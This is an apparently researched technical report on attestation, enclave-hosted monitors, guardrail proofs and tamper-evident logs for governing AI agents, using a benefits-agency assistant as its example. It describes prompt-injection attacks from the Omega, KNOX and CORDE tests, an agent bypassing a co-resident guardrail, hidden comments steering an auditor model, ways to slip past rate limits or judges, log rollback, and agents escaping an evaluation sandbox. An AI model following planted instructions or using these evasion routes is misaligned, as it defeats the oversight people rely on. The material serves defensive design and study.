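Chantasantitam and colleagues extend the approach to large generative models by measuring an operation's inputs and outputs. They define eight kinds of evidence. Three concern datasets: how the data was processed, how an attribute is distributed in it, and whether two different hashes refer to the same data. Three cover training a model, modifying it (by fine-tuning, for example) and evaluating it. The remaining two cover a single answer and an answer within a longer conversation. The enclave puts the name of the operation, a challenge from the requester, and hashes of the inputs and outputs into the data that the chip signs.

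Evaluation is the most useful of these for a role. The evidence contains hashes of the model, its tokenizer, the test set and the score. The agency could demand proof that its model had refused, for example, 98% of the requests in a test of improper exports. It could then link this proof to evidence about a particular answer, because the model's hash appears in both. This comes closer to attesting conduct than anything in the manifest, but the score covers only the questions in the test.

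Training data needs a different kind of hash, because datasets can be too large for protected memory and training programs read their records in random order. A register-style chain would give a different value for each order. The system instead gives every record *b* a number h(b) and multiplies these together:

`MSH(M) = product of h(b)^(M_b)`

M is the collection of records, and M_b is the number of times *b* occurs in it. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, which on its own would let a malicious host reorder records without detection. The system therefore hashes each record together with its position in the dataset.

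Chantasantitam and colleagues built the system on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They report overheads below 11% for common operations, but the overhead depends heavily on where the data is stored. When they calculated an attribute's distribution across a collection of books, measurement added almost no time if the data was in protected memory, but the job took 577 minutes instead of 332 if the program read the records from disk.

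None of the eight definitions includes tools, credentials or permissions. The system can show how the benefits assistant's model was made and tested, and which model produced an answer, but the agency would still need the manifest to record what the assistant is allowed to access.

### Omega: binding components from several parties

The benefits manifest has one author, but many agents combine parts from several organisations. One company supplies the model, another writes the agent and perhaps an adapter, others run the tools, and a cloud company owns the machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed for such agents. It runs them inside a confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU.

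The agent's provider registers its program with a policy that can leave blanks for the customer to fill in. For example, a vendor might write "search only this database", and the agency would name the database. When someone first uses the application, Omega fetches the code, model, adapters and provider's policy, then hashes each one and keeps the hashes. After each task, it also hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result. The final report combines these hashes with the user's nonce. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because Omega measures only what is new and reuses the rest. In their tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and the model 15.6 seconds, while a task's input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

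Omega's policy language can set exact limits on an agent. A rule can specify which services the agent may contact, which functions it may call, with what argument values, and how many times. It can also require a person's permission. A policy engine outside the agent's program checks each message to a tool or another agent before forwarding it.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies in five attack scenarios with 20 user prompts each, using mock tools and an open model, GPT OSS 120B. They planted hidden instructions in the agent's context, such as an order to email a file of secret keys to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies, depending on the scenario, and never succeeded with them. Even with the policy active, the model still made fewer correct tool calls under attack (81% of prompts) than when nobody had tampered with its context (99%).

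The zeros show that the rules blocked attacks the team had in mind when it wrote them, but provide little evidence about attacks nobody anticipated. The prototype also lacked the hardware isolation that is supposed to protect the policy engine from the agents, so the tests did not cover attacks by an agent on the engine itself.

Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol. They showed that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the components and policies the user requested. The proof concerns the user who submitted the policy. At the benefits agency, that would probably be the IT department, so the case database would still have to compare the policy's hash with the one the head approved. Bodea and colleagues also list model attestation as Omega's defence against backdoored models. It stops someone from swapping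 in a doctored copy, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the approved model.

### Exact limits and limits of purpose

In one of Omega's scenarios, a user asks the agent to transfer 125 dollars to a seller, and a hidden instruction tells it to add 1,000 to the amount. Both transfers use an approved function on an approved service, so the policy asks the user to confirm. The zero for that scenario therefore depends on a person noticing the wrong amount.

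Exact limits work when the policy writer can name everything in advance, as with tools, file paths, network addresses and counts. *Resourced Authority* requires an agent's budget to be in units that hardware can meter, such as arithmetic operations, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), running time or tool calls, and leaves questions of meaning to a process outside the device. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* expresses doubt that policy writers can usually know the full range of an agent's actions. The benefits assistant is an easy case because it has one search tool. If it could write and run its own programs, "no exports" would have to cover every way a program can move data.

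"Help caseworkers answer questions about claims" limits the purposes an AI system may be used for. To update payments, a caseworker might ask which households have reported new income since March. An IT manager who is secretly scoring claimants for fraud might send the same request, so no rule based only on the request can distinguish the two uses.

Part of a purpose can be written as exact conditions that are checked using facts from other systems. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an agent can't carry out high-risk actions itself. It has to collect signed statements from independent services, and a fixed policy determines whether they suffice. In his example, a software release requires passing tests, approval from two reviewers and no serious vulnerabilities. The case database could similarly require a signed statement from the staffing system that the case belongs to the caseworker who is asking.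 That would block the IT manager, who has no caseload, but not a caseworker who asked about her own cases and passed the answers to a debt collector. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can request a permitted action for the wrong reason, or split a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps.

The rest needs judgement, from a person or another model. *Who Governs the Machine?* proposes scoring each request by how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, how unusual it is and how well it fits the task. A separate model would judge high-scoring requests by comparing them with the task's description. This judge has to work outside the agent's context, because otherwise the hidden instruction that misled the agent could mislead the judge too. This is a proposal without experimental results. The hardware could attest the judge's weights and instructions, which would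 show what model and instructions were used to approve a request, but not whether the judgement was good.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) leaves more of the judgement to people. Someone signs a mandate of limited scope for the agent, and particular actions can require that person's approval. The volume of approval requests is an obvious difficulty, and *Who Governs the Machine?* cites a warning from the security organisation OWASP that attackers may generate requests until the reviewers are exhausted.

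The purpose line still belongs in the manifest, although no machine enforces it. Because the line is part of the hashed file, nobody can reword it later without changing the hash, so an auditor can compare how the assistant is used with the purpose the head approved.

### Updating and withdrawing a role

The signature on an old manifest stays valid after a newer version replaces it. Suppose version 3 included an export tool for a pilot project that ended last year. An administrator who wants the tool back can reinstall version 3 without forging anything, because the head's signature on it still verifies. The chip will then sign an accurate quote for that version.

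The verifier therefore has to know which version is current, and drop the old reference value when a new one replaces it. The service that releases the database password needs the same update. Accepting any manifest with the head's signature would be less work, but it would let version 3 back in. The loader could also refuse old versions itself if it had a counter that only goes up. Omega uses such a counter to stop anyone from restoring an old copy of an agent's stored memory. An ordinary file with the latest version number would not be enough, since whoever controls the disk can restore an old copy of that too.

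An expiry date inside the signed file limits how long a forgotten manifest stays valid. The verifier should check the date against its own clock, because the server may get the time from a host that the operator controls. But expiry is too slow for an emergency. If the agency discovers on 2 October that the search tool leaks bank details, it can't wait until 31 December for the manifest to expire.

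That requires revocation, which means telling every relying party that version 7 is no longer acceptable. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar problem with access tokens, which can remain valid long after the reason for issuing them has gone. They point to the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which lets an identity provider notify services as soon as it withdraws access. At the agency, the notice should go to the case database, which can cut the assistant off immediately. The server may keep running version 7 from memory.

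Replacing the manifest on a running server is also awkward. If the loader extended the register with version 8 after version 7, the register would hold a combination of the two. A verifier set to accept only version 8 would reject the combined value, although it could be set to accept that value too. Restarting the server is simpler. With several servers, the agency would restart them in turn and accept both versions for about an hour.

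Revocation also makes the system depend on the network. If the database refuses access whenever it can't reach the revocation service, a fault in that service stops every caseworker's searches. If it allows access anyway, an operator can keep using a revoked role by blocking the connection. *Resourced Authority* holds that an agent at work must never depend on reaching the governing authority. The licence it describes carries a fixed budget, and the hardware meters use locally and stops it when the budget runs out. For the benefits assistant, the equivalent might be a pass that the database accepts for one day or 2,000 results, whichever comes first. An operator who blocked the revocation notice could then keep using version 7 only until the pass ran out.

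## How a monitor in protected memory checks actions

Version 7 of the benefits manifest lists a monitor, with one hash for its program and another for its rules. The monitor approves or blocks each search the model requests. It runs in an enclave so that the IT department, which administers the server, can't quietly edit the rules.

Suppose a caseworker asks whether a household has reported new income since March. The model writes a request for the search tool, including the household's case number. The software around the model has no password for the case database, so it passes the request to the monitor. The monitor checks that the request uses the listed tool, is limited to 50 results and keeps the hourly total under 400. If the request passes, the monitor adds the password and forwards the request to the database. It also signs a record of the request and the verdict for the log.

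That signature must be traceable to the chip. The monitor can create a signing key inside the enclave at start-up and put the public key in a single quote, which is quicker than getting a new quote for every verdict. Anyone who has checked that quote can then use the public key to check any number of verdicts.

### Identity, coverage and judgement

A signed approval is good evidence that an action was acceptable only if three conditions hold. The monitor must be the approved one (identity), every action must reach it before taking effect (coverage), and it must distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones (judgement). Attestation supports identity, and coverage depends on how engineers connect the system. Neither attestation nor the way the system is connected improves the monitor's judgement.

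Identifying the monitor requires measuring its settings as well as its code, because feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can change a program's behaviour without changing its code. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits, which treated unmeasured settings as a major source of vulnerabilities. If the benefits monitor had a "log only" setting for testing, an administrator could turn it on, and the monitor would record forbidden searches without stopping them. Both hashes in the manifest would still match unless the measurement included that setting.

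Measuring the monitor does not ensure that the model's actions pass through it. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that a confidential virtual machine does not itself restrict what its software sends over the network or writes to disk. The benefits agency could block every network route except the one through the monitor. Giving the monitor the only copy of the database password would be stronger, because a model that found another route still could not log in.

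The agency also has to decide what counts as an action. Its monitor checks requests to the search tool but not the answers that caseworkers read. If the head of the programme is worried about what the assistant tells people, the monitor has to check the answers too.

Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system that enforces coverage inside the program's code. It labels each piece of data with the user it came from, and anything the program computes from that data keeps the label. The program can send labelled data outside only after a separate service has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. An automated analysis checks the code for ways around this requirement. The guarantee still depends on trusting the software that runs the language model to handle each request separately and not communicate with the outside on its own.

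The timing of the check also matters. AEGIS, the system for supercomputers in *Attestation is All You Need*, watches system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or making a network connection. It sends signed evidence to a central verifier at intervals, for example every second. The verifier can then slow the agent down, withdraw its access, or suspend or end its job. This catches an agent copying a large dataset, but a search returning 50 case files could finish before the evidence arrives. The benefits monitor avoids this by holding each request until it reaches a verdict.

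### Proving that a guardrail ran

A company can advertise a safety filter for its AI agent but leave it switched off, and a user in a chat window cannot tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent's developer prove that a particular open-source filter, or guardrail, ran before a response went out, without having to reveal the agent's own prompts.

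The developer starts an enclave with a wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures the wrapper. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. Inside the enclave, the agent's only configured connection to a language model runs through a local server, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. When a user wants proof, the enclave produces a signed document with the wrapper's measurement and a hash:

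`d = Hash(x, r)`

Here x is the user's input and r is the response. The user computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code, recomputes d from the conversation, and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people on messaging platforms. It ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, where the user has to trust Amazon's virtualisation software to measure the code correctly. They simulated three kinds of tampering. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the signed document, the signature check failed in all 100 trials. When they changed the response after the enclave had signed it, the hash failed to match in all 100 trials. These results, like those in Sokolov's four cases, are predictable from the properties of hashes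 and signatures.

The guardrails and the responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. For example, a content check that took 421 milliseconds on an ordinary server took 547 in the enclave. Each attestation took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour (about $138 a month), because it has to hold its whole operating system and all its software in memory. That is more than 18 times the price of a small server that could run the same agent without an enclave, which costs $0.0104 an hour (about $7.50 a month). The difference would be small for an organisation that already rents GPUs for its model.

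In the version that Jin and colleagues connected to the messaging service Telegram, the signed document covered the response but not the user's input. A user could therefore prove that the agent answered "No" after the guardrail ran, but not what the question was.

The guardrails made many mistakes. On a public set of chat messages, Llama Guard 3, a small classifier from 2024 that labels messages as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages and correctly passed 89% of the safe ones. Of the messages it flagged, 59% were unsafe. A fact-checking tool caught 81% of false answers but accepted only 61% of true ones. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their system as proof of safety. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent has found wording that gets past the guardrail. The agent could then give misleading advice along with a valid proof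 that the guardrail had checked it.

The proof also doesn't establish which model produced the verdict. The wrapper used the internet to reach Llama Guard 3, which ran on an outside service. The attested code specifies which service to call, but the measurement doesn't cover the model's weights, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust the service to run the model it claims to run.

### Checking each action against a plan

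*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies a monitor to regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one. The regulator needs reliable records of what the system did, and the company wants to keep its model secret. KNOX runs the agent and its monitor in a confidential virtual machine, with the models on an attested GPU, and gives the regulator signed records without revealing the model's weights.

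KNOX splits the agent in two. One part, a planner model, reads the user's prompt before the agent has read anything from outside, and lists in order the tool calls the task should need. KNOX adds the regulations that apply, the system calls those tools require, and stopping conditions such as a time limit. Duddu and colleagues call the result an attested policy manifest. KNOX's planner writes a new manifest for every prompt, whereas the benefits agency's role manifest is signed by a person and stays in force for months.

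A second model, the executor, carries out the task and reads the emails and web pages where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Before each tool call, the monitor compares the call with the manifest and blocks it if it fails any applicable check. The monitor logs every call and verdict in an execution graph, a linked record that can also represent several agents working in parallel, and a single quote covers the whole graph.

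The prototype ran on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Duddu and colleagues adapted their test cases from a prompt injection benchmark with 333 tools, and used executor models from three families. The regulations were GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, the American law on health records.

| What the monitor checks | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
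|---|---|---|---|
| The tool call is the next one in the plan | Compares hashes | 100% | 100% |
| The action's system calls are on the permitted list | Exact rule | 100% | 100% |
| No stopping condition applies | Exact rule | 100% | 100% |
| Sending the data complies with GDPR or HIPAA | Language model | 82% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the tests treat the plan as the correct answer, and an exact comparison will always find a call that differs from the plan. The tests don't measure whether the plan is good, and the planner is a language model that could write a bad one.

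Exact matching also requires the plan to fix each tool call's parameters in advance, but an agent often learns what it needs along the way. If a caseworker asked the benefits assistant to find a claimant's previous household and check its reported income, the second search would need a case number that only the first could supply, so a planner that had read only the prompt couldn't specify the second search. The tools in the tests returned placeholder responses, so the tests probably included few tasks of this kind. Duddu and colleagues accept that their monitor may block harmless actions, but they argue that in a sandbox the share of blocked actions is useful evidence for the regulator, even if blocking makes the agent less helpful.

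The system-call result in the table covers only calls that pass through the monitor. A compromised tool can make other calls while it runs, and these bypass the monitor. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the violations, including all those that passed through it but only 48% of those made from inside a tool. Adding operating-system restrictions raised the overall rate to 100%. These restrictions block whole types of system call, limit which files the agent can open, and cap totals such as the number of running processes.

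KNOX sets these restrictions separately for each prompt, and the quote doesn't prove that it installed them. The quote covers the state of the machine at launch and the list of permitted calls, but not the filters that enforce the list. Duddu and colleagues suggest extending a runtime register with the filters, but leave this to future work. In discussing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, they say that a verifier could confirm that the kernel had enforced a ban on network access. This claim about sandbox escapes is too strong until the quote also covers the filters.

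KNOX's attestation and checks added less than 1% to the running time in every test. A hardware quote took about 4 milliseconds and a signature with the enclave's own key about 0.1, while the models took seconds or minutes. The 1% doesn't include the slowdown from running in an enclave, which Duddu and colleagues estimated at under 7% from earlier benchmarks. Jin and colleagues measured a much longer delay, mainly because they compared their system with a server that had no enclave.

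The threat model for KNOX assumes that the host is untrusted, including its operating system and the software that manages its virtual machines. It also includes an attacker who controls the outside content the executor reads. It excludes anyone with physical access to the machine, and it assumes that the planner and executor are standard open-weight models from trusted public sources. A planner with hidden aims is therefore outside the threat model.

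KNOX also assumes the user's prompt is legitimate. If the IT manager at the benefits agency asked for a list of claimants ranked by likely fraud, the planner would plan how to produce it, and only the check against regulations might stop that plan. To enforce a role, the monitor would have to reject any plan that went beyond the manifest the head had signed.

### How rules and judges fail

KNOX's first three checks are fixed rules, and its fourth is a judge, a language model used to decide whether an action is acceptable. The rules and the judge tend to fail in different ways.

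A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and persuasion can't change it. It fails in cases that its writer didn't foresee. In tests of AEGIS, fixed constraints alone detected 75% of the attacks. Adding a list of known injection patterns raised this to 100%, but such a list isn't reliable against new attacks. The AEGIS paper notes that attackers can also disguise known patterns to avoid detection.

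However, a gap in a rule is usually easy to understand and close once someone notices it. An auditor can see just by reading the benefits monitor's hourly limit that it wouldn't stop a script slow enough to stay under the limit.

A judge can handle cases that no written rule covers. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, a hospital's scheduling agent sends a patient's test results to an insurer for payment. Sending the same results to a marketing company would need a different legal analysis, although the agent might use the same email tool in the same way. Writing exact rules for every such combination would be very hard. The judge in KNOX instead applies the text of the law to the sender, the recipient, the patient, the type of information and the reason for sending it.

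A judge makes mistakes that no one can find by reading its weights. KNOX's judge blocked every illegal disclosure with two executor models, but only 81.8% with the third. The judge was the same model each time, so the difference presumably came from what the executors sent and how they sent it. KNOX blocks only what the judge labels "non-compliant", so a disclosure labelled "not applicable" can go ahead, although Duddu and colleagues say someone should check it by hand.

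An attacker can also keep trying. If a classifier caught 54% of harmful requests, as Llama Guard 3 did, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 84% chance of getting at least one of three requests through. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than that. False alarms also add up. At a rate of 11%, they would block about 110 of every 1,000 legitimate requests, and an agency with that many interruptions would soon be under pressure to turn the monitor off. Newer judges may well do much better than a small classifier from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge with a known error rate.

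The text a judge reads can also mislead it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditor model that examines a company's private code and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The company could hide a comment in the code telling the auditor to answer "true". The design doesn't stop the auditor from reading such comments, and relies on the signed transcript to reveal them. This helps only if someone who is allowed to see the transcript reads it. KNOX gives its judge a short description of the action instead of the agent's whole conversation, which leaves less room for hidden instructions.

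Users need the guardrail's code to compute the expected measurement, but publishing it lets a dishonest developer run a private copy and try different wordings until one gets through. Enclaves can help keep the rules secret, which would make this harder. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes work by OpenMined, an organisation that builds software for studying private data, in which outside researchers test a company's model with questions the company can't see. The company then can't train its model on those questions. A secret guardrail would similarly be harder for developers to prepare for, but users would have to trust whoever had inspected it.

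Attestation can help outsiders measure a judge's error rate. If the quote identifies the judge's weights and instructions, an outsider can run the same judge on a large set of examples, as Duddu and colleagues recommend. The result applies to the deployed judge as long as the examples resemble the real cases. The company can't substitute a weaker judge after the test without changing the hash.

It makes sense to use rules wherever someone can write them and a judge for the rest. In KNOX, an action must pass every applicable check, so an attacker who fools the judge still can't make a tool call outside the plan. A system that let the judge grant exceptions to the rules would lose this protection.

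### Sharing an enclave with the agent

An enclave protects the programs inside it from the host, but not from each other. This matters when the monitor shares an enclave with the agent it is supposed to restrain.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge a danger in their design, which runs the unmeasured agent in the same enclave as the guardrail. An agent that could run arbitrary commands there could bypass the guardrail, for example by submitting an unchecked response for signing. The hardware would still produce a valid document with the approved measurement, because the wrapper was the approved one when it loaded. To prevent this, they let the developer supply only prompts, not executable code. That may be acceptable for a simple chatbot, but many agents need their own code.

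KNOX also puts the planner, executor and monitor in one confidential virtual machine. The executor can't write to the execution graph directly, and the operating system limits what it can do, which is considerably better than no separation. But this protection depends on the operating system inside the enclave. If the executor exploited a serious flaw in that operating system, it could reach the monitor's memory and the key that signs the verdicts, then sign approvals for actions the monitor had blocked.

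A stronger design puts the monitor in its own enclave. Shiina and colleagues do this with the service that records disclosures, and the two enclaves attest to each other before exchanging data. For the benefits assistant, the monitor's enclave would hold the database password and the signing key. An attacker who took over the agent completely could only send requests to the monitor, which would apply the same rules as before. The database should accept connections only from the monitor, so that blocking messages between the enclaves stops the assistant's searches instead of letting them through unchecked.

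A middle course is to divide one confidential virtual machine into compartments. Bodea and colleagues' agent platform, Omega, does this with nested isolation that separates agents, models and users' data. Compartments avoid a network connection for every check, but they rely on more shared software than two separate enclaves do.

Separation also limits what the monitor can observe. A monitor in a separate enclave receives the requests the agent sends, but not the system calls the agent makes inside its own enclave. The 48% result for KNOX shows how much a monitor can miss when it checks only requests. A careful design would therefore combine an outside monitor for requests with operating-system restrictions around the agent.

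### Reporting to an outsider without exposing private data

Monitoring usually requires someone to read other people's data, but a monitor in an enclave can read the data itself and report only its conclusion. Without one, a regulator checking that the benefits assistant never exported case files might ask for its full records, which would include the income and family details of thousands of households. Attestation lets the regulator check which program reached the conclusion, and lets the agency check that the program sends only that conclusion.

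*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes a simple version of such a monitor. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data securely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt, and build both into the system along with a fixed output format. The model can read the business's code and database but can't change anything. It can output only "YES" or "NO", and both parties are notified if it finds a violation.

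Keeping the prompt fixed is as important as limiting the answer. A regulator who could ask any number of yes-or-no questions could extract almost anything, since 20 answers are enough to pick out one item from a million. A model that could choose when to answer might also pass on information through its timing. *Agentic Witnessing* mentions attacks that infer what a model is processing from the time it takes to produce each word, and says that yes-or-no answers should leave little to measure.

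Commercial AI companies face a similar conflict between privacy and misuse detection. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data for 30 days, while OpenAI has developed Private Safety Processing, an automated system intended to detect misuse without keeping customers' prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately.

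OpenAI's new system for detecting misuse lets a customer's content stay on infrastructure the customer controls. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), automated software looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives a signal indicating the type of activity. The customer can investigate the alert using its own records and share details if it wants to appeal. However, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. For some customers and models, it also reserves the right to keep content in encrypted logs that its staff will not read unless the law requires it.

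To verify independently that staff can't read the content, rather than trust a promise that they won't, a customer would need attestation of the program that reads the prompts and produces the signal. The customer would also need enough information about the program's code to know what the signal can contain.

Shiina and colleagues argue that limiting the format of a report isn't enough, because even a short report may reveal more than intended. CORDE therefore lets users inspect every disclosure of their data afterwards. In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret, then told the user only the opening hours. The user could find the outgoing message in the record, but only after the secret had been sent.

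The user then asked the service provider to investigate the leak, without revealing the secret to the provider. A second agent read the conversation inside the enclave and reported that a malicious instruction on the page had caused the leak. CORDE recorded this report, which did not include the secret, before sending it to the provider.

Recording the disclosures added 0.44% to the time taken on a benchmark of agent tasks with frequent calls to outside services. The design assumes the provider wants to avoid getting caught. A provider that didn't care could declare an encrypted message that only it could read, or hide information in ordinary-looking text. The user would have a complete record of the disclosure but be unable to understand it.

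An outside auditor also has to consider machines that have no monitor. Gloria Z explains that the software managing a physical server could start a second confidential virtual machine that runs a different model or skips the checks. The monitored machine could not detect this, because enclaves are isolated from each other. At the benefits agency, the second machine could not read new case files without the database password. But an auditor enforcing an international limit on AI development would care about the computing itself. Gloria Z gives a rough estimate for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If its owner diverted 1% of that capacity, the hidden work would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. She suggests comparing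 the declared work with the data centre's power use and network traffic, but considers the problem one of the hardest in the field and says it has no settled solution.

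## How signed logs record what was done

An auditor who receives a folder of the benefits monitor's signed records can check each signature, but can't tell whether anyone has removed some records or changed their order. A signed log links the records so that the auditor can check the whole collection. One entry might look like this:

```
number:      48,112
time:        5 October 2026, 10:42:07
caseworker:  login 0317
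request:     search_cases, case 20418873, reported income
verdict:     approved
manifest:    version 7
```

### Chains, checkpoints and trees

The simplest link is a hash chain. For each new entry, the log writer (the program that keeps the log) computes a running hash:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)`

Each hash in the log depends on every entry so far, so changing entry 400 changes h_400 and every later hash. A TPM extends its registers in much the same way.

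Someone who controls the whole log could recompute those later hashes, so the log writer periodically signs the latest hash and the number of entries, and sends this checkpoint to someone beyond that person's reach, such as the agency's outside auditor. If an administrator later rewrites entry 400, the recomputed chain won't produce the hash the auditor holds.

Chains are slow to check because, to confirm that one entry belongs to the log, the auditor has to hash every entry between it and the next checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events, while their own prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

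The prototype uses a Merkle tree. The log writer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The checkpoint is now the signed root. In a log of eight entries, an inclusion proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, hashes the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root.

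Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of one million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 640 bytes.

A consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof, shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor holds a checkpoint for four entries and the log has grown to eight. The old root covers the left half of the new tree. The log writer supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If nobody has altered the first four entries, the result matches the new root. Other log sizes can need a few more hashes, but the proofs stay short.

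These trees have had plenty of use. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, relies on them, as Nordberg (2014) wrote in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. The 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which is fast enough for a benefits agency.

The proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log writer may be dishonest and that at least one auditor is incorruptible. If the log writer knows that nobody will check a particular checkpoint, it can tamper with the entries that checkpoint covers.

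### Missing endings, old copies and double histories

An intruder who breaks into the server will probably want to delete the latest log entries, because they may show how the break-in happened. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. Hash links don't reveal it, because a chain that stops at entry 47,000 is just as valid as one that stops at 48,112. Sequence numbers would reveal entries missing from the middle of the log, but deleting the latest entries leaves no gap in the numbering.

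A recent checkpoint held elsewhere would reveal the deletion by showing that the log once had 48,112 entries. If the log writer sends a checkpoint every minute, an intruder can remove about a minute of history unnoticed. The log writer has to send checkpoints even when it has nothing new to record, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the log is idle or the connection has been cut.

Ma and Tsudik designed another remedy for machines that rarely contact the outside. The log writer folds each new signature into one combined signature for the whole log, then erases the separate ones. To cut off the last entry, an intruder would need the combined signature from before that entry, which the log writer no longer has. But checking one entry requires checking the whole log.

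This defence assumes that the attacker gains access only after logging has begun. An operator has access from the start, and could copy the log and its combined signature at noon and restore both at 3 p.m., erasing the entries made in between.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to rollback, which means restoring an old copy of saved state. An enclave's protected memory doesn't survive a restart, so the program inside reloads its state from a disk that the host controls. Encryption can stop the host from reading or editing the saved state, but not from supplying an old copy, which is still genuine. An operator could stop the log writer at entry 48,112, restore the state it saved at entry 47,000, and start it again. The log writer would then sign a new entry 47,001 with its genuine key, creating a second signed history.

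A monotonic counter, like the one in Omega, prevents this. The log writer saves the counter's value with its state, and after a restart it refuses any saved state whose value is lower than the counter's current one. If the power fails after the counter advances but before the log writer saves its state, the restart looks like a rollback. Someone needs the authority to approve a recovery, and at the benefits agency that person shouldn't work in the IT department.

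The counter can be on a different machine. If the outside auditor holds the latest checkpoint, the log writer can fetch it at start-up and resume only from a state that matches. The request needs a nonce, or the operator could replay an old response from the auditor.

An operator could also keep two versions of the log. The head of the programme might receive one without the overnight searches, while the security team receives the full one. Both versions would have valid signatures, and each reader could get valid proofs for the checkpoints they had seen. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers exchange checkpoints, or that the log writer publish them where everyone can see the same ones.

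Witnesses routinely compare checkpoints. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last one the witness signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. To get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, the operator would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The two signatures would identify that witness as being at fault.

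*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has a single custodian keep the log of an agent's actions. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a draft IETF design for registers of signed statements. In Emirdag's version, the agent's operator signs a record of each significant action, such as a payment or access to regulated data. The custodian checks the record's sequence number and its link to the previous record, adds it to the log, and returns a signed receipt. It rejects records that arrive more than 300 seconds after the operator's software captured them, which leaves little time to rewrite them.

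The draft says its guarantees are void if the operator and the custodian are the same organisation. If they are separate but collude, they can invent or remove records together, and a reader who relies only on that custodian's receipts will not notice. A set of witnesses makes such collusion harder. Emirdag's proposal is an individual draft, due to expire on October 15, 2026. One competitor, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), defines a signed format that covers an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces.

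Sending a log to outsiders also creates a privacy problem. Emirdag limits it by recording hashes of sensitive values instead of the values themselves. This works badly for short values. An eight-digit case number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes to find the match. To prevent this, the log writer should mix a secret random value into each hash and reveal that value only to someone entitled to check the entry.

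### What a stolen key can change

Anyone who steals the log writer's signing key can sign new entries, and may be able to replace old ones that nobody outside has seen. Forward security protects the old ones. Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this property for logs, and describe a similar system by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey in which the log writer changes its key after every entry:

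`A_(i+1) = F(A_i)`

F is a one-way function, so it is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The log writer uses key A_i to make a tag for entry i, then erases the key. The tag is a message authentication code (MAC), a short number that only someone with the key can compute or check. A thief who takes A_500 can calculate A_501 and every later key, but can't work back to A_499.

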